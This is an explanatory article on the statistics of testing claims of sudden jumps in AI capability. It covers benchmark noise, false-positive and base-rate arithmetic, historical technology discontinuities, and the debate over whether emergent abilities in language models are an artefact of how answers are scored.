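# Testing claims of sudden jumps in AI capability: baselines, noise and false positives

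## What a claimed jump is and what it is compared with

A claimed jump is a report that the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rose faster or more abruptly than earlier progress would lead one to expect. Such reports usually rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Scores on most benchmarks rise as developers build larger models and train them better, so a record score from a new model is not surprising in itself.

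Several well-known claims of this sort concern language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while large ones did well. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability.

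Checking any of these claims requires a null model, which describes what the data would look like if there had been no jump. It can be as simple as a straight line drawn through past scores. Without one, "faster than expected" is meaningless, because nobody has said what to expect. The right null model depends on the kind of claim.

### Three kinds of claim

**Sharp appearance with scale** means that performance on a task is near chance in the smaller models of a family and well above chance in the larger ones. Suppose a company trains five models of increasing size by the same recipe and asks each to multiply large numbers. The four smaller models get 0%, 1%, 0% and 2% of the answers right, and the largest gets 58%. Researchers often call this an emergent ability, which Wei and colleagues define as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by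 extrapolating from the smaller models.

This comparison is across model sizes, so the trend over the years is not relevant. Under the null model, a skill improves smoothly with size, and a scoring rule turns that skill into a score. If the rule gives credit only for a perfect final answer, the score can stay at zero while the answers get steadily closer to correct. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves but thought it was an incomplete explanation at best, because they saw the same pattern on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick the right category.

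**A level jump** is one model scoring well above the line fitted to earlier models. Suppose the best score on a capability index has risen by one point a month for three years, and a new model scores 155 when the trend line is at 143. That model is twelve points, or a year of progress, ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of jumps in older technologies, measures them the same way. In its example, progress has been two units a year, and the last data point, from five years ago, was 600 units. A new invention then reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, which AI Impacts counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

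For a level jump, the null model is the old line, extended to the new model's release date, plus the usual scatter of models around it. A model twelve points above the line is extraordinary if earlier models nearly always landed within two points of it, but not if they often missed by ten points in either direction.

**A slope change** is a lasting change in the rate of progress, starting at a date called the breakpoint. The same invented index might rise by one point a month until the end of 2024 and by two points a month from then on. No single model has to stand out. The null model is one straight line through the whole period, with the same scatter as the real data. The analyst has to search data simulated from it for a breakpoint in the same way as the real data, because trying every possible date and keeping the one with the largest change in slope will find some change in any noisy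 series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore ran their search on simulated data that contained no acceleration and counted how often it reported one.

Level jumps and slope changes can occur together, and public health researchers have a standard way of pulling them apart. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They compare hospital admissions for acute coronary events after the ban with a counterfactual, the old trend carried forward as if there had been no ban. If T is time counted from the break, and X is 0 before the break and 1 after it, the model is:

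Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Here β₁ is the old rate of change, β₂ is the sudden shift in level and β₃ is the change in slope. An analyst who expects only one kind of change leaves the other term out. Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist that analysts make this choice before looking at the outcome data, because picking whichever version fits best makes them more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect. In the Italian case, an immediate drop in admissions was medically plausible because the acute effects of passive smoking fade quickly, and admissions fell by about 11%.

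A law has a starting date, but nobody knows in advance when a new AI training method will show up in the scores, so researchers usually have to estimate both the date and the kind of change from the data. In Epoch AI's best-fitting description in 2026, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

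### How far luck can move a score

Noise is variation in a score that does not reflect a difference in capability. Some of it comes from the choice of questions, which may suit one model more than another. Some comes from sampling, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The score can also vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

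Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions. What one wants to know is the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. The benchmark score is only an estimate of that share, and another draw of questions would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical size of the miss. For questions marked right or wrong, with a share p correct out of n questions, it is:

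SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true level, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true level of roughly 40% to 60%.

Comparing two such models makes things worse, because both scores carry an error. Standard errors combine through their squares, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 14. If one model scores 50% and another 60% on separate sets of 100 questions, the gap is compatible with no difference at all. (It is compatible with a large difference as well; the test is simply too short to say.)

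Testing both models on the same questions reduces the noise, because they tend to find the same ones hard and part of the luck cancels out. By Miller's formula for such paired comparisons, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' question-by-question results would cut the standard error of the difference from 7 points to 5, and the gap needed from 14 points to 10. Longer tests also help, but slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Without pairing, it takes 2,500 questions to bring the gap needed from 14 points down to just under 3. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a software library for such calculations, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

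The formula somewhat understates the uncertainty on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

For a level jump, the new model's distance above the line has to be large compared with both the noise and the ordinary scatter of models around the line. A small standard error shows only that the new model really is better at such questions than the line predicts, and some earlier models were also above it because models differ in real ways.

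### False alarms and missed jumps

A method's false-positive rate is how often it reports a jump when there is no real one. The 14-point rule has a false-positive rate of 5%, because the scores of two equally good models will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors about one time in twenty. The choice of 5% is a convention that AI research took from other sciences.

Power, the share of real jumps of a given size that a method detects, is often lower than people assume. On two 100-question tests, a true gap of 14 points will reach the 14-point threshold only about half the time, because luck pushes the observed gap below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power, a common target, the true gap has to be about 20 points. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate takes about 969 questions, even with paired questions and no randomness in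 the answers.

With a fixed amount of data, reducing false positives increases the chance of missing a real jump, and vice versa. In the 100-question example, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the gap required to claim a jump from 14 points to 18, and reduces the chance of detecting a true 20-point gap from about 80% to about 60%.

Both errors do harm. A false alarm distorts forecasts and can lead governments to adopt rules for a situation that does not exist. If a real jump goes unnoticed, people lose time to prepare for its consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short web account of the work by Ho and colleagues, presents the detection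 of accelerations as an early warning for the same reason. A fairly high false-positive rate may be acceptable in an early warning, provided that people treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### How often an alarm is right

The probability that an alarm is right depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that contain a real jump, as well as on the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right.

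The pharmacologist David Colquhoun works through the arithmetic for drug trials in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014), and the same arithmetic applies to claimed jumps. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claimed jumps are real. A method with 80% power flags 80 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 that are not real, so 80 of the 125 flagged jumps, or 64%, are real. If its false-positive rate is 40%, it flags 360 that are not real, and only 18% of the flagged jumps are real. The search that Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data had an average false-positive rate nearly that high, at 38%.

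Another way to put it is that an alarm multiplies the odds of a real jump by the power divided by the false-positive rate. At 80% and 5% the factor is 16. At 80% and 40% it is 2, which is not much to set against long odds. With 80% power, the chance that an alarm is right comes out as follows:

| Base rate of real jumps | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2% |
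| 10% | 64% | 18% |
| 50% | 94% | 67% |

Low power also reduces the share of alarms that are correct. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* repeats the 10% example with a power of 30%, which it describes as common in neuroscience, and the share falls from 64% to 40%.

The weak point in this reasoning is the base rate, which someone has to supply. *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'* argues that Colquhoun's assumption that 10% of scientists' hypotheses are correct is too low, and that if 55% are correct, only about 5% of positive results will be false. Colquhoun's later paper, *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, concedes that a valid base rate is hardly ever available, but shows how much the false positive risk depends on it. For a result that luck alone would match or beat once in 200 tries, the risk is 3.4% if half of the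 effects tested are real and 24% if only one in ten is.

The obvious source of a base rate for jumps in AI is the history of other technologies. AI Impacts collected its cases partly for that purpose, and in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) it calls the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". Smaller jumps are presumably more common, so a base rate means little unless it specifies how big a jump must be to count.

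### Many looks at the data

So far each alarm has come from a single test. A new model usually comes with scores on many benchmarks, and each one is another chance for luck to produce something striking. Suppose an analyst tests 20 independent benchmarks at a false-positive rate of 5% each, and there is no real jump on any of them. The chance that all 20 stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. So there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. (That this is the same figure as in the base-rate example is a coincidence.)

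Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests, which allows each of the 20 benchmarks a rate of 0.25%. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive to about 5%, but a test on one benchmark that would have detected a real jump 80% of the time now detects it only about 41% of the time. Colquhoun considers the correction too harsh for this reason and prefers methods that limit the share of positive results that are false.

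AI benchmarks are not independent, however. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number for its overall capability and could predict most benchmark scores fairly well from it. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this number accounted for 71% of the variation on average. A model that happens to be somewhat above the trend will therefore tend to be above it on many benchmarks. This makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than 64%, but it also means that false alarms tend to occur together, so ten benchmarks that all show a jump for the same model are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

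Analysts can also vary the starting year of the trend line, the breakpoint or the way answers are scored, as well as the benchmark. Each alternative they try is another look at the data, even if it isn't reported. Correcting for multiple looks requires knowing how many there were, and readers seldom know this because people tend to publish the striking ones.

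## Up to 2020: how often technologies have jumped

Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts spent about five years looking for jumps in the history of technology, to learn how often they happened and so get a possible base rate for AI.

AI Impacts did not choose technologies at random. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how it gathered about ninety suggestions from readers, friends, a Quora question and a bounty for good examples, and found some by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then looked for historical data on related metrics, favouring those that seemed likely to contain a jump. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. The finished work covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship sizes, bridge spans and the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

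### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' measure, years of progress at the old rate, comes down to a simple formula. If the last record was m₀ at time t₀, the new one is m₁ at time t₁, and the old rate is r:

jump in years = (m₁ − m₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

Suppose a metric rises by 4 units a year and stood at 100 two years ago, so the trend line is now at 108. A new entry at 120 is 12 units above the line, which is a jump of 12/4 = 3 years. For a metric that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses logarithms. If the metric doubles every five years, an entry at eight times the trend value is three doublings, or 15 years, early.

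Because of the subtraction at the end, a metric that doesn't change for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once has a jump of zero.

The researchers calculated the old rate as the average change between an earlier record and the latest one. They judged by eye whether the trend was linear or exponential and when it began, and after two jumps in a row they usually treated the faster pace as the new trend. They recorded every jump of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". A point can also land far from the trend line because the line was a poor guess, so a researcher judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend and called those that did "robust".

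### The jumps they found

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 15 had at least one of more than 100. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 of those were large. Because one invention can produce jumps on several metrics, the 14 come from just ten events:

| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
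| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
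| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |

Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic, and the flight of 1919 shows why such a metric is prone to jumps. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none counted until one had the range to make the crossing. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed in 1903 at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919, aeroplanes were four times as fast as ships. The range requirement turned steady improvement into a jump, as an all-or-nothing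 scoring rule can.

Large robust jumps occurred on average about once per trend every thousand years (0.1% a year). They made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The group had called the base rate "extremely low" in earlier writing on AI, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress.

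Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record for superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a real jump is a reason to expect faster progress to follow.

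### How the count depends on the choices behind it

AI Impacts is open about the selection of cases. Since the researchers went looking for jumps, they describe their frequencies as at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. (Even the upper bound is shaky, because they examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.)

The choice of metric matters as much. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of roughly 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but of 54 years in the height of the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. Most of the jumps, 73 of 88, come from the 16 trends that measure a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The six trends that measure how well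 a product does its main job, which is closer to what AI benchmarks are for, had two jumps, neither large. Six trends are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that the overall figure of 88 jumps in 38 trends should not be applied to AI.

The size and number of jumps also depend on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy ships used for comparison followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. On that curve, the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years. The Navy's own record then has no jumps, whereas the standard method finds eleven in tonnage and eight in displacement. So 19 of the 88 jumps, all from two closely related series, depend on the choice of curve.

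Incomplete historical records can also create false jumps. Two cotton gins from the 18th century appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts thinks this could easily be due to ignorance of earlier machines. A very slow trend can make even a trivial advance count as a large jump. Beauvais Cathedral, at 153 metres, was two metres taller than the previous record for a standing structure, but counts as more than a century of progress because heights had risen so little over the preceding millennia.

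The robustness test removed the cathedral and the cotton gins, but it depends on one person's judgment. Grace expected further checking to change many details, though she would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

### Chess, image recognition and Go

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of more than ten years.

For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The ratings therefore don't cover Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. The best rating rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. That jump was partly an artefact, because the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as a strong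 new program, Rybka 3.

The image recognition case is AlexNet, a neural network that entered the annual ImageNet competition in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other team in the first three years mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead of the trend on the raw error rate, 4 years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years ahead on its reciprocal. The competition had run only twice before, and two annual results cannot show which of these scales gives a straight line. A ten-year threshold is also a poor fit for a field this young. Most people in the field would call a lead of 3 to 6 years over a two-year-old trend a leap, although it is small compared with the discontinuities for pyramids and bridges.

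The 38 trends do not include Go. AI Impacts' list of research projects, quoted by the forecaster Nuño Sempere in *Discontinuous Progress*, calls it a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for hardware. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that it "broke trends on Go performance" with very little innovation. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* replies in part that deep learning was already improving Go programs before AlphaGo, which narrows the gap slightly but does not close it, and that AlphaGo's rating varied with the hardware it ran on. The earlier trend is also uncertain because programs seldom played in human tournaments, which made early ratings unreliable, according to the Go programmer David Fotland, cited in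 AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. AlphaGo was probably ahead of the trend, but we can't tell by how many years without adjusting for hardware.

### A less selective sample

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 discontinuities as big, or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust jumps, which gave him 4 in 50, or 8%. AI Impacts' own figure was 32% of trends.

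This sample is less skewed, but its measurements are much less rigorous. Sempere relied on his own impressions and suspected that his interest in the subject produced false positives. In the comments on the post, a member of the AI Impacts team compared the eight technologies that both projects had examined. Sempere had listed seven as plausibly big jumps and the other as possibly a medium jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of the eight.

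Sempere's yearly rate of about 0.1% matches AI Impacts' figure, but the agreement is weak because his rate depends on the start date he chose. He multiplied a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump by a 1% chance per year if it does. The 1% comes from counting years from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever is later. Counting from the first mention of each technology, which can be thousands of years earlier, lowers that 1% to 0.1%. For AI he raised the two estimates to 30% and 2%, and admitted that he had no principled method for doing so.

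One of his reasons was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest model announced a few months earlier. A commenter objected that GPT-3's accuracy in predicting text had followed a known scaling law, so any jump was in spending, not in the technology. Sempere checked the published curves and agreed that they showed no jump in prediction error. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could still have jumped in a skill such as reasoning or writing code.

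None of these rates can be used directly to calculate how often an alarm is right. The 8%, 24% and 32% are shares of technologies or trends that had a jump at some point in their history, whereas a claimed jump concerns one new model. AI Impacts' figure of 1.4% of new data points is closer to what the calculation needs. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 19% of alarms would be correct. But at that rate, an AI index with ten new records a year would have a large jump about every seven years, while the yearly rate of 0.1% implies one every thousand years. The two figures differ so much because most of the old records came years or decades apart.

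Both figures also refer to jumps of a century or more. Claims about AI models, including the one about Claude Mythos Preview, concern far smaller leads. Grace lists the distribution of smaller jumps as an open question.

### Steady improvement: the Performance Curve Database

Ordinary steps are easier to study in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which records the unit cost of products such as transistors, aluminium and beer. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used 62 of its series, each 10 to 39 years long. They fitted several rules to the data up to a given year and compared the forecasts with later costs. The most accurate rule predicted cost from the total amount produced so far. The generalised form of Moore's law, which assumes that cost changes by a constant percentage every year, was nearly as accurate.

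Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this law into a null model and tested it on 53 technologies. If y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the usual yearly change and n(t) is that year's random deviation from it, with a standard deviation of K. This is a random walk with drift. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the deviations accumulate, unlike scatter around a straight line. If an analyst estimates μ from m past yearly steps and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m).

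Suppose K is 2 units and the analyst has 16 past steps. Four years ahead, the typical error is √(4 × (4 + 16/16)), or about 4.5 units, so an entry 5 units above the forecast is unremarkable. If the analyst had assumed a fixed line with a scatter of 2 units, the same entry would have been 2.5 standard deviations above the line and looked like a jump. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. They also allowed for good years to follow good years, which makes long runs above the old trend even more likely.

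Their data contain real breaks in the trend, but these are not large or common enough to make forecasting fail. Rates of cost change vary widely between technologies. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper every year since 1980, while the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, is about the same as in 1890.

The database has clear limits as a baseline for AI. Its series run from 1929 to 2013, according to Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), so they end before today's language models. They track cost, not capability, and each has its own unit. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which uses them as a pre-AI baseline, therefore treats only their slopes as comparable. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended coverage to nearly all definable technologies by estimating yearly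 improvement rates from patents, but these rates don't show whether progress was steady or came in jumps.

The selection of series is also biased in the opposite direction from AI Impacts' choice of trends. Nagy and colleagues included all the series they could find that had no missing years and whose unit kept the same function throughout. Those conditions favour products that changed gradually. A sudden switch from sending messages by ship to sending them by telegraph would be hard to fit into such a series, so the database probably makes progress look steadier than it was.

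## 2020 to 2023: abilities that seemed to appear suddenly, and the objection to the metric

The history of ships and bridges shows how often a new record lands far above an old trend. The best-known early claims about language models were instead about abilities that appeared suddenly as models were scaled up, starting with arithmetic.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The tests included ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind, and only exactly correct answers counted. After seeing some solved examples, the eight models, from smallest to largest, got 2%, 4.1%, 3.5%, 4.5%, 8.9%, 11.9%, 55.5% and 100% of two-digit additions right. The largest model was probably calculating rather than reproducing memorized answers, since OpenAI found only 17 of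 the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

Accuracy on three-digit addition rose abruptly with model size. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out that every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), instead falls along a smooth, predictable curve as models grow. A developer could therefore know fairly well how much the next model would improve overall without knowing what it would be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues saw this as a safety problem, because a harmful ability might also appear with no sign of it in smaller models.

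### BIG-bench and the list of 137 abilities

The largest source of further examples was BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Scores rose steadily with model size on most tasks, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, and two of them had to agree on every task they labelled emergent. They used judgment rather than a numerical rule because any cut-off for "near-random" performance would also have been subjective. They labelled 67 tasks emergent. GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA was the first to beat chance on 25 of these, and PaLM, a later Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, was the first on the other 42.

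One of their best examples from outside BIG-bench is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in its main trial, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much computation.

In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Jason Wei, the lead author, added 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and 19 other tasks and prompting methods to the list. The total of 137 overstates the amount of independent evidence. Forty-four of the MMLU subjects are listed because of a single comparison between two models, in which DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance with 70 billion parameters but not with 7 billion. Size was also not the only factor. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters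 beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason.

### BIG-bench's measure of a breakthrough

BIG-bench also had a numerical measure of abruptness, which its creators called "breakthroughness", and a companion measure called linearity. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. Arrange the models by size, and call the change in score from each model to the next a step. Then:

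linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Here I is the gap between the best and the worst score, made negative if the best score comes from a smaller model than the worst score. If the score rises by the same amount at every step, the mean and the median are equal, and linearity and breakthroughness both equal the number of steps. If nearly all the improvement comes in one or two steps, the median step is tiny and breakthroughness is large. For GPT-3's two-digit addition, which has seven steps, linearity is about 4 and breakthroughness is about 33, whereas a straight line would give 7 for both.

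The baseline for these claims was chance. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) explains that BIG-bench puts its tasks on a common scale by computing (raw − low)/(high − low), where the low score can be what random guessing would get. This shows whether a model does better than guessing, but testing whether its score rose more abruptly than it would under steady improvement requires a null model of smooth progress. Training runs weren't repeated either, so nobody could tell how much a score depended on random variation between runs.

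A poor test can inflate the breakthroughness score. If the small models all score exactly zero because the test is too short to register their rare successes, the median step is zero and breakthroughness is infinite.

### How steady improvement produces a sharp curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, supplied the missing null model, a small mathematical model that makes predictions. Others had already suspected the scoring. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had found that the loss on correct arithmetic answers fell smoothly as models grew, and the BIG-bench team had suggested that the metric might explain part of the abruptness.

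Suppose a model's loss per token falls as a power of its size N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative

The probability p of getting a single token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer is L tokens long, the scoring rule demands that all of them be right, and errors are independent, the probability of a correct answer is:

exact match ≈ p^L

A gentler measure is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls in proportion as p rises. The table compares the two:

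| Chance of getting each token right | All 5 tokens right | All 10 tokens right | Wrong tokens per 10, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be correct, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per token still fails nearly nine times in ten. A smaller gain in percentage points, from 80% to 99%, then raises its success rate on the whole answer from 11% to 90%.

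BIG-bench's "breakthroughness" measure can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough when answers are scored by exact match. Suppose six models have per-token accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%. Breakthroughness is about 5 when calculated from those accuracies, as it would be for a straight line. It is about 11 when calculated from exact match over ten tokens, although the underlying skill is the same.

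The formula also fits GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. Combining the two equations gives a curve with two unknowns, which we can solve for using the scores of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The curve then implies scores of about 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters and 0.002% at 2.7 billion, in line with the near-zero scores that Ganguli and colleagues describe. This is a weak test, because many other curves would also be close to zero at those sizes, and the fit requires the loss on these answers to fall more than eightfold for every tenfold increase in size. Still, it shows that a single smooth curve could produce the sharp rise in scores.

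Schaeffer and colleagues admit that treating errors in different digits as independent is a simplification. A model that fails to carry a 1 is likely to get the next digit wrong as well.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice and there are no probabilities to multiply. Wei and colleagues had relied on such tasks when they called partial credit an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading has a threshold. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 49% scores 0, and at 51% it scores 1. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability of the right answer and 1, falls just slightly, from 0.26 to 0.24. But the total score jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

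### Tests too short to see rare successes

The second mechanism Schaeffer and colleagues describe is the length of the test. A test of 100 questions cannot produce a score between 0% and 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of getting every question wrong. Models with true rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% will therefore usually all score zero on this test, hiding a hundredfold improvement. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the number of questions needed is roughly 3 divided by the success rate, or about 3,000 for a model with a rate of 0.1%.

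Exact match makes the problem worse because it lowers small models' scores into this range. On multiple-choice tests, small models score around chance instead of zero, and sampling error can hide their progress. One task that Wei and colleagues examined in detail, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions, so a score's standard error could be up to 9 percentage points.

Gaps between model sizes can also make a curve look abrupt. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60% on MMLU at 280 billion parameters, while its smaller versions scored under 30%. The largest of those had 7 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the score rose gradually or suddenly in between.

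### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four publicly available sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers rose only at the larger model sizes. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

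This is the most direct of the three tests because only the scoring changed. But four model sizes are few for judging whether performance improves smoothly, especially with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Abilities that really appear suddenly should look sudden under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated breakthroughness across BIG-bench and found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly on some tasks under multiple-choice grading, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer's team rescored those tasks with the Brier score.

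The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it must be compared with how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks used them, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. The LaMDA comparison avoids this problem by keeping the tasks and models fixed.

**Deliberately produced jumps in vision models.** Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce them through the choice of metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed threshold, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a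 group correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that this is what happened with language models.

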